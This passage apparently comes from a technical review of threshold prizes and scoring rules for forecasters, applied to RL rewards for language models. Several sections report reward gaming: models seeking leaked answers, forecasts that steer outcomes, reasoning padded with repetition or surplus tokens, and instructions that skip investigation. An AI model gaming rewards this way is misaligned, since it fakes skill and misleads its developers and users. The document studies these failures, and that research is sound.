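In the rival-launch example, the manufacturer can find the right starting rule by adding $15,000 to the original payments whenever no launch occurs, whatever the consultant reported. This would not affect a risk-neutral consultant's choices, because neither research nor the report changes the expected value of the added payment. The resulting rule pays $20,000 for either correct answer, $15,000 for a false prediction of a launch, and nothing for failing to predict one.

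Suppose ρ is 2, so the consultant values an even chance of $20,000 at about $5,700. The formula leaves the payments of $20,000 and zero unchanged and lowers the $15,000 to about $10,500. This consultant would spend up to about $4,300 on research, compared with about $800 under the original rule. Paying more than half the budget for a wrong answer encourages research because it makes predicting a launch less risky. The expected payment also rises considerably, but this principal gains nothing from saving money.

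To choose these amounts, the manufacturer has to know how risk-averse the consultant is. Suppose it doesn't know, and wants honesty from any consultant. Liu and Saona prove that, leaving aside reports of complete certainty, only one kind of rule then lets the payment vary with the report. It pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome the consultant called more likely occurs, and a fixed lower amount otherwise. If the lower amount is zero, the rule pays the same prize for any correct answer.

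That prize makes honest reporting the best choice for everyone, but it does not motivate everyone equally to do research. In the first section's example, research was worth 25% of the budget to a risk-neutral analyst. It would be worth about 26% to a mildly risk-averse analyst, because research makes the payment safer. As risk aversion increases further, this value eventually falls towards zero.

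### The best payments compared

In this table, a threshold prize for a question with distinct answers means the same fixed reward for every correct answer.

| Assumption | Best payment | Does a threshold prize survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount of precision about a number, with little prior knowledge (Wu) | Fixed prize within a margin | Yes, if the errors meet Wu's condition |
| One piece of research on a yes-or-no question | Reward for a correct answer, larger for the less likely one | Yes if both answers start equally likely, otherwise usually not |
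| Many cheap samples | Logarithmic rule, if the principal can impose large losses | No |
| Small refinements that could occur at any belief | Quadratic rule | No |
| A search over time | Unequal rewards, sometimes with pay for a wrong answer or rewards that fall over time | Not in general |
| Free choice of what to learn | Payments set by the desired beliefs | Only for some desired beliefs |
| Distinct answers, with research that finds the truth or nothing | Reward only for a match | Yes with a hard budget; a principal who wants to save should vary the amounts |
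| Profit from an investment | At most two different bonuses | As one bonus for extreme returns, in symmetric cases |
| A risk-averse agent who pays for research in money | Payments adjusted to the agent's risk aversion | Yes if the rule must be honest at every level of risk aversion |

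## Outcomes that are noisy, late or influenced by the forecast

A threshold prize needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. The heat pump manufacturer may have only a rough measure of the market, or may have to pay the consultant years before the outcome is known. It may also change the outcome by acting on the forecast.

### A principal with a noisy measurement

Suppose the manufacturer never learns the true size of the market and relies on its own survey. Wu treats the survey as a signal with precision λₚ and a normally distributed error that is assumed to be independent of the agent's. The manufacturer, as the principal, pays the prize if the agent's report is within the margin of the survey result. Shao and Fang's principal also had noisy feedback, but on a choice among distinct answers.

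An agent with a signal of precision λ expects the survey result to be centred on that signal, so it still reports honestly. The two errors add up, which gives a combined precision of

Λ = (1/λ² + 1/λₚ²)^(−1/2)

If both precisions are 5 and the prior is uniform, one combined standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.283, instead of 0.2. That is 2,830 heat pumps instead of 2,000. With a normal prior of precision λ₀, λ² + λ₀² replaces λ² in the formula.

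By Wu's Proposition 3, a threshold prize is still optimal for every cost function when outcomes are noisy. The noise only makes precision harder to achieve, so Theorem 1 still applies. The best margin is now one combined standard deviation, unless the principal has to widen it to get the agent to accept.

The noise does weaken the incentive. At the best margin, an extra unit of precision earns the agent a fraction λₚ²/(λ² + λₚ²) of what it would earn with an exact outcome, which is half when the survey is as precise as the agent. In the worked example with a cost of 0.1 per unit of precision, a survey with a precision of 5 raises the best margin from 2,070 heat pumps to about 3,600 and lowers the agent's precision from 4.84 to 3.34. If the manufacturer kept the old margin, the agent's precision would fall to 2.69.

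Only the manufacturer sees the survey, so it could lie about the result to avoid paying. Wu's principal has no reason to lie because it gains nothing from unspent money. A principal that valued savings might need a third party to run the survey.

### A shared mistake

The formula fails if the two errors are correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gap between report and survey is

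1/λ² + 1/λₚ² − 2ρ/(λλₚ)

If both precisions are 5 and ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of this gap is 0.2, the same as if the survey were exact. The hit rate then makes the forecasts look better than they are.

Correlation also changes which research wins the prize. Suppose the manufacturer takes its figure from a trade magazine whose estimate has a standard deviation of 3,000 pumps. With a margin of 2,000, a consultant who copies the magazine always wins, while one who surveys distributors independently wins 42% of the time, even though the survey is more accurate, with a standard deviation of 2,000. A consultant who finds a mistake in the magazine's estimate therefore has the best chance of winning by repeating it.

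The same problem can arise when one language model grades another, or grades itself. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to look for leaked answers in web pages and to make forecasts from those pages. The paper warns that the judge and the forecaster may misread a document in the same way. A prize based on such a judge would reward the forecaster for sharing the judge's misreadings.

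### Paying before the answer arrives

Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, considers a firm that hires a consultant to predict the long-term profitability of a new product. Profits take years to appear, so the firm must base payment on early data such as sales and customer satisfaction. The consultant can choose what to learn, and the firm can pay bonuses of any size but cannot impose fines. Like Wu, Xia assumes that the two sides' errors are independent given the truth, and considers this likely if neither side knows the other's sources.

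A table can show the probability of each early result under each possible truth, with a row for each truth and a column for each result. Once the firm sets a payment for each result, the agent has an expected payment in each row. The lists of expected payments that the firm can create this way make up the column space of the table.

Research also has a marginal cost at each conclusion it can lead to, which is the extra cost of shifting the agent's belief slightly towards each possible truth. By Xia's Theorem 1, the firm can induce a feasible piece of research exactly when the difference in marginal costs between any two of its conclusions lies in the column space. The agent refines its belief until further refinement costs as much as it earns, so the firm must be able to match those costs with its payments.

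If no row of the table is a weighted combination of the others, the column space contains every possible pattern of payments, so the firm can induce any feasible research. This holds even if the early data are very noisy. With only two possible truths, any informative early data are enough.

But a noisy outcome requires a larger prize to motivate the same research. Suppose the product is equally likely to succeed or fail, and early sales correctly indicate which 60% of the time. The firm pays the consultant $20,000 if the report agrees with early sales. Research that raises the consultant's chance of being right from 50% to 75% raises the chance of winning the prize only from 50% to 55%, so it is worth $1,000 to the consultant. It would be worth $5,000 if the firm could wait and pay based on the product's actual outcome. Xia's firm can restore that $5,000 incentive by raising the prize to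 $100,000, but Wu's principal cannot because its budget is fixed.

With three possible truths, a firm may be unable to pay for some research, however much it offers. Suppose demand will fall, stay level or rise, and the chance of good early sales is 20%, 50% or 80% respectively. A consultant who is certain that demand will stay level expects a 50% chance of good early sales, and so does one who thinks a fall and a rise are equally likely. Any payment based on early sales has the same expected value under both beliefs, so the firm cannot use it to pay for research that only tells them apart. Recording early sales as weak, average or strong could solve the problem if the two beliefs then give different chances for these results.

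Xia also compares early indicators by how much it costs to provide incentives with them. One indicator is right 70% of the time whether the product succeeds or fails. Another is positive for 80% of successes and 50% of failures. Neither indicator is better for every decision, but a contract based on the first always costs the firm less.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

Training a forecasting model requires outcomes for thousands of rollouts. The outcome of a live question is known only once the event is over, and Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Forecast-Dojo* that this delay makes training impractical. A developer can instead use questions that have already resolved and hide from the model everything published after a chosen cutoff date.

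*Future-as-Label* trained models this way, and a follow-up, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (both by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to 8,041 yes-or-no questions that resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports, or suspend them, before March 1, 2026. The model saw only news published by January 15. A separate system determined the outcome from later articles without seeing the forecast.

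Forecast-Dojo also lets the model do its own research. It replays 1,568 events from the prediction market Polymarket, each at several past dates. The model can search a collection of 18.8 million news articles, but only those dated on or before the day of the forecast.

### Winning with a leaked answer

If the hidden answer leaks, the model can win the prize without investigating. In the worked example, careful research wins 68% of the time at the best margin, while using a leaked sales figure always wins. The margin normally has to narrow as the forecaster improves, which widens the gap. At half the margin, the same research wins 38% of the time, while using the leak still always wins. Under GRPO, rollouts that find leaks therefore tend to score above their group's average, so training teaches the model to look for leaks, which doesn't help it forecast events that haven't happened yet.

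Web search often reveals the answer to a resolved question, even with a filter for pages from before the question opened. El Lahib and colleagues retrieved about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions, using Google's filter. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%.

They then tested a model on 93 questions for which Google had returned such a page. When the model read only pages without later information, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as with no pages and barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. When it read pages that revealed or strongly hinted at the answer, its score improved to 0.108. A developer who saw only the second score could easily mistake the effect of leaked answers for skill at research.

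Some pages leaked later information because their owners had updated them or because a sidebar linked to recent news. One page listed its last update as 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Another had a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that listed no war, which almost answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024. Search rankings can leak later information too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022 prominently displayed articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas war only in 2023.

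*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether retrieved pages directly describe events after the cutoff. This check would catch the sentence about Finland but could miss the timeline or a biased ranking. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web instead. These exclude later updates, but Ye and colleagues point out that an article wrongly dated before the cutoff would still reveal later events.

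A frozen archive also doesn't remove what the model memorised before this training began. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) treated any data dated after the model's first decision as a leak, and found memorised outcomes harder to remove. In a cricket-betting task, the model won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by market odds, which is consistent with the model remembering some results. For a storm-insurance task, they altered the historical storms so that the model could not recognise the season.

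### A forecast that changes the outcome

Now suppose the manufacturer builds exactly as many heat pumps as the consultant forecasts. It cannot sell more than it builds, so sales equal demand or the forecast, whichever is smaller. Before doing any research, the consultant believes that demand is normally distributed, with a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000. The margin is 2,000.

If the consultant reports 50,000, they win if demand is at least 48,000, which happens 69% of the time. If they report 40,000, they win if demand is at least 38,000, which happens 99.9% of the time. Research can barely raise that chance, so the consultant does none and reports 40,000. The manufacturer then builds 40,000 pumps and almost certainly sells them all, which makes the forecast accurate but loses the manufacturer about 10,000 sales.

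Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem for probability forecasts. They call a forecast a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after taking its effect into account, and use this as their standard of honesty. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p of a bank run, and readers react by withdrawing money or leaving it in. The actual probability becomes

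f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The three honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, forecasting 10% or 90% gives an expected score of 0.09. But if the system forecasts a run with certainty, the actual probability becomes 94.6% and the expected score improves to 0.054, the best available. The score therefore rewards an exaggerated forecast that makes a run very likely.

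Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations in which only one forecast is honest and another scores better. If the effect of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome entirely. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

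With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, the principal can design a rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but the penalty for a given misreport must then be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had earlier found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

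### Forecasts for each possible action

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests asking what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. The manufacturer could ask what sales to expect if it builds 40,000 pumps and what sales to expect if it builds 60,000. If the forecast affects sales only through the number of pumps built, it cannot change the answer to either question.

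The agent can still influence which forecast the principal checks. Suppose the manufacturer asks for sales forecasts under two expansion plans and chooses the plan with the higher forecast. Sales have a standard deviation of 4,000 under the first plan and 1,000 under the second. With a margin of 2,000, an agent that forecasts honestly wins the prize 38% of the time under the first plan and 95% under the second. The agent therefore does best to forecast almost no sales under the first plan, because the manufacturer then chooses the second and never tests the false forecast.

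Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such steering in general, and offer two remedies. One is to reward the agent according to how well the principal's decision turns out, plus a proper score small enough not to affect which decision the agent prefers. To set the size of that score, the principal has to know the smallest difference in expected benefit between any two decisions.

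The other remedy removes the reward for choosing an easy question. The principal collects several outcomes under the same forecast and subtracts the error due to chance to estimate how far the forecast was from their true distribution. An honest forecast then does equally well on hard and easy questions. This requires at least two outcomes for every action the principal might take, so it does not suit a one-off expansion. Boeken and colleagues also mention Hudson's (2025) proposal to have several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

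### Outcomes that training cannot move

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest another approach for AI systems. The developer holds the distribution of outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast to fit it, then observes how the new forecast changes the outcomes, and repeats both steps. Under suitable conditions, this leads to an honest forecast. If several honest forecasts are possible, the starting point determines which one the system reaches, so the system has no incentive to pick the one that is easiest to predict.

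Training on resolved questions also keeps the outcome fixed, because the event was over before the first rollout. If the manufacturer sold 50,000 pumps last year, a rollout that forecasts 40,000 is wrong and can't change that number. If the developer later trains the model on live forecasts that people have acted on, that training again rewards the model for steering the outcome.

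## What makes effort costly for an AI system

A consultant stops making calls when another call would cost more than it adds to the expected prize. But a model in training spends no time or money of its own on a web search. If the developer rewards only the forecast, a rollout with forty searches earns the same reward as one with none when their forecasts have the same error.

### The contract as a training reward

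Wu's paper is about contracts with experts, so matching its terms to those of reinforcement learning is an inference that the theorem does not prove. The closest match is a reward with a charge for effort. The agent in the contract receives its expected payment minus c(λ), the cost of its precision. A developer can imitate this with

h − κn

where h is 1 for a forecast within the margin and 0 for a miss, n is the number of searches or tokens, and κ is the charge for each one. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a reward of this form, a task reward minus a multiple of the response's length, as a common way to control length.

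| In the contract | In training | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a forecast | Reward for a rollout | The reward changes the model instead of paying it |
| Budget | Largest possible reward | Only its size relative to the charge matters |
| Cost of precision | Charge per token or search | The developer usually sets it |
| Hidden precision | Sharpness of the forecast after research | The developer can estimate it over many questions |
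| Refusing the contract | No equivalent | The model can still answer without research |
| The best level of precision | The behaviour that training reaches | Training moves in small steps |

Suppose one search gives a heat pump forecast with a standard deviation of 4,000 units, and n independent searches reduce it to 4,000/√n. A forecast within 2,000 units of the actual figure wins a prize of 1. If the trainer deducts 0.02 per search, the expected reward is highest at nine searches, and the forecast wins 87% of the time. If the deduction is 0.04, the best number of searches falls to six and the forecast wins 78% of the time. With no deduction, another search always raises the expected reward.

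The same is true of most other sensible rewards. With luck held fixed, higher precision means a smaller error, so a reward that never increases with the size of the error can only stay the same or rise. A threshold prize, a bell-shaped reward and a quadratic score all favour as much precision as possible. The choice between them still affects which report is truthful and how quickly the model learns, but not how much research is best.

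Removing the penalty for length does not guarantee longer research, however. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics with GRPO and a reward for correct answers alone. Its responses became 26% shorter while its accuracy stayed at 88.8%, presumably because much of the original text had not been helping. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), by contrast, a larger model's responses grew steadily from about 500 tokens as its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 2% to 37%.

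### A price that the developer sets

In Wu's model, the principal can choose the agent's payment but not the agent's cost of effort. A developer who cares only about precision can set the penalty for effort to zero, which may help more than any change in the shape of the reward. The theorem is relevant when the developer has another reason to penalize effort, such as the cost of computing or a limit on how much text the model can process.

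The developer can also vary the token penalty by question. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an adaptive penalty that is larger per token on easy questions, where the model already succeeds often. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) tests a version in which the penalty per token is proportional to the success rate, so each token is penalized nine times as much on a question with a 90% success rate as on one with 10%. A manufacturer cannot adjust the value of a consultant's time in this way.

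A contract also has to be attractive enough for the agent to accept it, while a model in training cannot refuse. GRPO's comparison within each group gives a rollout with reward r an advantage of

(r − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Adding 5 to every reward also adds 5 to the mean, so the advantages do not change. A fixed deduction that no rollout can avoid cancels in the same way. In the earlier contract, a licence that cost half the prize forced the manufacturer to double the margin, but a developer could leave the margin unchanged if the same amount were deducted from every rollout's reward. If a rollout can avoid the deduction by guessing at once, the developer faces the manufacturer's problem, because research must then yield a higher reward after the deduction than guessing does.

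The same subtraction removes limited liability. Rewards of −1 for a miss and 0 for a hit have exactly the same effect as 0 and 1, so the developer can use the unbounded quadratic penalty that the manufacturer could not. The developer can also offer an enormous reward for an almost exact forecast. But dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of extreme rewards and penalties. In a group of 16 rollouts with one hit and no charge for effort, the hit has an advantage of about 3.9 whether the prize is 1 or 1.7 million. Likewise, under squared error, one wildly wrong forecast gives the other 15 almost equal advantages.

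### Training that overshoots

Wu's agent compares every level of precision and picks the best, whereas training starts from the model's current behaviour and shifts it towards the rollouts that beat their group's average. Training can therefore improve on the current level of effort without ending up at the best one.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters using a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token, so the penalty for 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a correct answer. After 50 steps, the model's responses to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward on those problems still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the token penalty was larger than the reward lost to wrong answers.

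One of the rewards Lee and colleagues tested was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.3 times the fraction of an 8,192-token limit that the response used. Before training, the model answered 88.8% of the test problems correctly, using 5,553 tokens on average. After 400 steps, it answered 86.8% correctly with 3,279 tokens, and after 1,200 steps, only 68.0% with 561. Putting these figures into the reward formula gives about 0.68, 0.75 and 0.66. The reward therefore rose and then fell below its starting value, which a badly chosen length penalty cannot explain.

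Groups with no correct answer are part of the explanation. Rewards in such a group differ only because of the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of that penalty. With two wrong answers, the shorter has an advantage of +1 and the longer −1, however small the penalty and however close the lengths. Lee and colleagues describe these updates as explosive, but by their own formula the advantage stays at 1, and only the advantage per token of difference grows without limit as the lengths get closer. Either way, a tiny penalty can have a large effect. A penalty on wrong answers thirty times weaker than the bonus for short correct ones still reduced accuracy to 65.8%. All eight methods that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that did not. The experiments used a single small model.

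This is a problem for the analogy, because a consultant pays for research whether or not the forecast wins, so the reward that most closely copies the contract is the kind that collapsed. A narrow margin would make the problem worse. If each rollout has an independent 5% chance of a hit, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no hit, and in those groups training favours the forecast that took the least effort.

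A developer can instead penalize length only in successful rollouts. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies an accuracy reward by a brevity reward that is zero for wrong answers, because a simple length penalty encourages answers that are too short and wrong. Lee and colleagues add two controls, measuring length against a running average for correct answers and weakening the pressure for brevity when accuracy drops. A model trained with their method reached 88.4% accuracy with 62% fewer tokens than the original model. One of their two runs without these controls also collapsed, so penalizing only successful rollouts was not enough by itself.

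This change can also alter how much research is best. In the heat pump example with a charge of 0.02, the best number of searches is still 9 if the charge applies only to hits. On a harder question, where one search leaves a standard deviation of 16,000, the best number rises from 6 to 16, because most forecasts miss and their searches are not charged.

The timing of these costs also differs from the contract. A consultant bears the cost of each call as it happens, but the model receives one total at the end of a rollout. *Length Value Model* points out that training then requires working out which parts of a long response were worth their cost, and proposes estimating the remaining length at each token.

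### Habits and calculations

A model could come to make nine searches per question in two ways. It might read that each search carries a penalty of 0.02, estimate how much the next one would improve its chance of a hit, and stop when the gain is too small. Or it might make about nine out of habit, because rollouts with about that many searches scored well in training. If the penalty later doubles to 0.04, the first model cuts back to six searches, while the second keeps making nine until a developer retrains it.

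Wu's agent is of the first kind. For a model with habits, the theorem can identify the reward under which the best possible behaviour is most precise, but training still has to find that behaviour. A token charge changes which rollouts become more likely, and the model need not represent the charge, so it would be misleading to say that the charge makes the model dislike tokens.

The distinction also matters when questions differ from those used in training. A model that calculates how much research to do could do more when research is unusually valuable, while a model acting from habit would do so only if training had linked the amount of research to features it can recognise in the question.

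### Paying for visible effort

The developer can count searches and tokens and could reward them directly, which may seem simpler, but these counts do not measure precision. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* reports that one model's wrong answers on hard competition problems averaged 14,700 tokens, against 8,060 for its correct ones. The greater length partly reflected the difficulty of the problems.

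Nohara and colleagues trained families of models with different penalties on length and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On one set of competition problems, a model that averaged about 6,600 tokens answered 24.7% correctly, while one trained without a penalty averaged over 12,000 and answered 19.5% correctly. When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often as length increased. But longer reasoning also widened the spread of individual answers, whereas research in Wu's model only narrows it.

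Rewarding length directly can therefore buy the wrong thing. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* tested a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus the fraction of the maximum length that the response used. Responses grew longer and performance fell, partly because more of them ran out of space before reaching an answer. Several other projects found outright padding:

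- In *Chart-RVR* (2025), which rewarded longer reasoning about charts, some models filled the space with line breaks or repeated characters.
- In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A penalty on repetition led to shorter reasoning and better results.
- *ATLAS* (2026) rewarded special tokens that were meant to support visual reasoning. Without a penalty for overuse, the model produced up to 18.7 per response, and its average score on a visual test was 47.0 instead of 51.3.

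The last case is the closest to a forecaster that earns a reward for each search. If searching has no downside for the model and every search earns a reward, the model gains as much from a useless search as from a useful one. Setting a target does not solve the problem. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates search queries for users, notes that a model rewarded for reaching an exact length can fill the remaining space with repetition. The report adds that short reasoning is hard to judge, because it may mean that the user's intention was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without looking at the input.

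Rewarding length does not always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model that had earned a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. It wrote six on average, and its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic per line than its wrong ones. Padding beyond three lines would have earned nothing extra. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) combined rewards for format and length, and found that repetition fell within 15 training steps and stayed low. A bonus with a ceiling seems safer than one that keeps growing, though neither kind of bonus measures whether the effort helped. A threshold prize avoids this problem by rewarding only the forecast.

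### Operators who pay for tokens

Once a model is in use, a company that sells its forecasts pays for every token and search. Because the company bears the cost of effort, it is an agent in the ordinary economic sense, even if the model is not.

When a client pays the usual price per token, the company profits from using a cheaper model instead of its best one, and the client cannot easily tell which it used. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying according to a quality score from an automatic evaluator, such as a set of tests for computer code. The client knows how each model tends to score but has only an upper limit on how much more the best model costs to run. The client therefore looks for the smallest budget that makes using the best model worthwhile for the company at any costs within that limit.

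They prove that the resulting contract has the same form as the best statistical test for telling the models apart. With two models, the smallest budget is the limit on the extra cost divided by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of scores. The same formula applies to the original heat pump example, where careful work costs an extra $5,000. The distance between the two normal error distributions is about 0.32, so the manufacturer needs a prize of at least $15,500, with a margin of about 2,720 units.

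If the scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property, the contract with the smallest budget pays the full amount for scores above a threshold and nothing for scores below it. Saig and colleagues derive this threshold by minimising the budget for a fixed quality, while Wu maximises the quality for a fixed budget.

They calculated contracts for three sizes of the same open model, using test results on two sets of programming problems. The easier set required the larger payment because the models' pass rates were closer together, which made the best model harder to detect. Not knowing the exact costs raised the payment by about 15% on both sets. They also used a conversation test that another model graded from 1 to 10. Among contracts that never paid less for a higher score, the one with the smallest budget paid nothing for the worst grades, a basic amount for most and extra for the best.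 Partial credit was useful there, which suggests that the grades did not have the likelihood ratio property.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the operator choose how many tokens to spend as well as which model to use. They assume that accuracy, in percentage points, rises with the token budget x towards a ceiling M:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

The operator receives a share α of the value of this accuracy and pays c for each token, with both in units where one percentage point is worth 1. Another token adds αMke^(−kx) to the operator's payment. The operator stops when this equals c, which gives

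x* = (1/k) ln(αMk/c)

The budget grows slowly with the share α, since doubling α adds (ln 2)/k tokens regardless of its starting value. If α is at or below τ = c/(Mk), even the first token is not worth its cost, so the operator spends nothing, as the agent did when the margin was too narrow. At higher shares, accuracy is M(1 − τ/α), so the client keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). With only one model available, the client keeps the most when α = √τ.

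A share of average accuracy is equivalent to a fixed prize for each correct answer. If an answer counts as correct when it falls within a set margin, the formula also gives the token budget that a threshold prize would induce. A different margin would change M and k.

Reasoning models need some tokens before they can give any answer, so Sreenivas and Larson add a burn-in period with zero accuracy. The burn-in adds the same number of tokens to the budget at every share, but it raises the share the operator needs to break even. They fitted the curve to six models on MATH (a set of competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning). The fits explained at least 98% of the variation in accuracy across token budgets.

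| Model | Ceiling on MATH | Burn-in tokens on MATH | Further tokens to reach half the ceiling | Ceiling on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 50% | 134 | 131 | 22% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 82% | 177 | 147 | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5B | 75% | 982 | 856 | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7B | 92% | 1,009 | 950 | 41% |
| Gemma 4, E2B | 84% | 430 | 436 | 59% |
| Gemma 4, E4B | 85% | 382 | 365 | 68% |

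The curves count an answer as correct at a given budget if the model happened to finish within it. They show how a model performs when an operator cuts it off. A model that planned for a short budget might do better.

In one pairing on MATH, a token from the larger Llama model costs four times as much as one from the smaller. Once its share reaches about 0.37, the operator should switch to the larger model. By the fitted formulas, the token budget then falls from about 695 to 590, while accuracy rises from 47% to 70%. A client who judged effort by counting tokens would think the operator was making less effort. The client should offer just enough to trigger the switch, because it then keeps about 45 points of value, compared with 37 under the best contract for the smaller model.

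Sreenivas and Larson then let a simple learning algorithm choose the model and the budget by trial and error. It learned to switch at a share of 0.41 instead of the predicted 0.37, and most of its other switching points on MATH were within 10–15% of the predictions. They also asked three larger language models to make the same choices from a description of the costs and recent results. These models generally switched to the better model as the share rose, but spent fewer tokens than was optimal.

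Training with a charge can also go wrong because of the burn-in period. Suppose a model writes so little that every rollout ends before the burn-in period is over. All its answers are wrong, so a slightly longer response increases the charge without earning any reward. Small training steps then lead the model towards even shorter responses, although a jump to a much larger budget would earn more than it added to the charge.

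### Models that know the price

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models respond to private costs when investigation benefits someone else. In the basic game, each of two agents has a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a query and giving up the chance to earn a reward on its own task. It can then post a warning before both agents make their final choices.

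To isolate the effect of cost, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that a query always led to team success and its absence always led to failure. An agent that did not query earned 0.35 for its own task. One that queried paid k and received a share α of a team reward worth 1. Querying was therefore privately worthwhile only if

α > 0.35 + k

Each model made 3,015 decisions across different shares and nine query costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the formula closely. The share at which it began to query in most cases differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. It never queried just below the boundary and always queried just above it. The average difference was 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

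Other behaviour did not fit a simple calculation of private gain. Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 98% of the cases where doing so reduced its own payoff. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46% of such cases overall, but in only 15% of those just below the boundary. Both models correctly answered every question about which action had the higher payoff, so they had not misunderstood the payoffs. Their explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and put protecting the other agent first. But how much a cost matters to a model may depend on the setting. When Fable 5 played the whole game without scripted partners, raising the query cost from zero to 0.15 reduced its query rate from 56% to 6%.

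Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that an incentive must affect what an agent can do or what it receives, and that wording alone is not enough. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. These results are compatible with Malenfant's, because Malenfant gave the models an explicit choice between two actions with stated payoffs. But Su's result suggests that telling a forecaster about a large prize may not make it research more thoroughly.

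Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite each model's instructions to raise the game score. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in the original game always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions told the agents to avoid that option. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of visible value, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. The new instructions had raised the score by letting agents skip the effort of investigating, which worked only while the original pattern held.

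A second method scored each set of instructions by its worst result in each group of games that looked identical but had different unsafe options. No rule based on the visible values could succeed in every game, so the agents had to investigate. In all five models that Malenfant trained this way, the agents kept querying when the pattern changed.

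## Experiments that train models on hit-or-miss rewards

The closest experiment to a test of threshold prizes for forecasts used delays on New York's transit network. In *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di trained language models to read a service alert and predict how many minutes the disruption would last. Their data cover 21,092 incidents since April 2020. The median incident lasted 13 minutes, but a few lasted more than a day and raised the mean to 42.6 minutes.

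### Three rewards for predicting a delay

For a forecast that misses by e minutes, with a tolerance of δ minutes, the study compared three rewards:

- negative absolute error, −e
- a threshold prize, which is 1 if e is below δ and 0 otherwise
- the shaped reward introduced earlier, 1 − (e/δ)^α within the tolerance and 0 outside it

Training ran for 100 steps, with eight rollouts per alert. Some runs used GRPO and others used DAPO, a variant that leaves out any group whose forecasts are all within the tolerance or all outside it.

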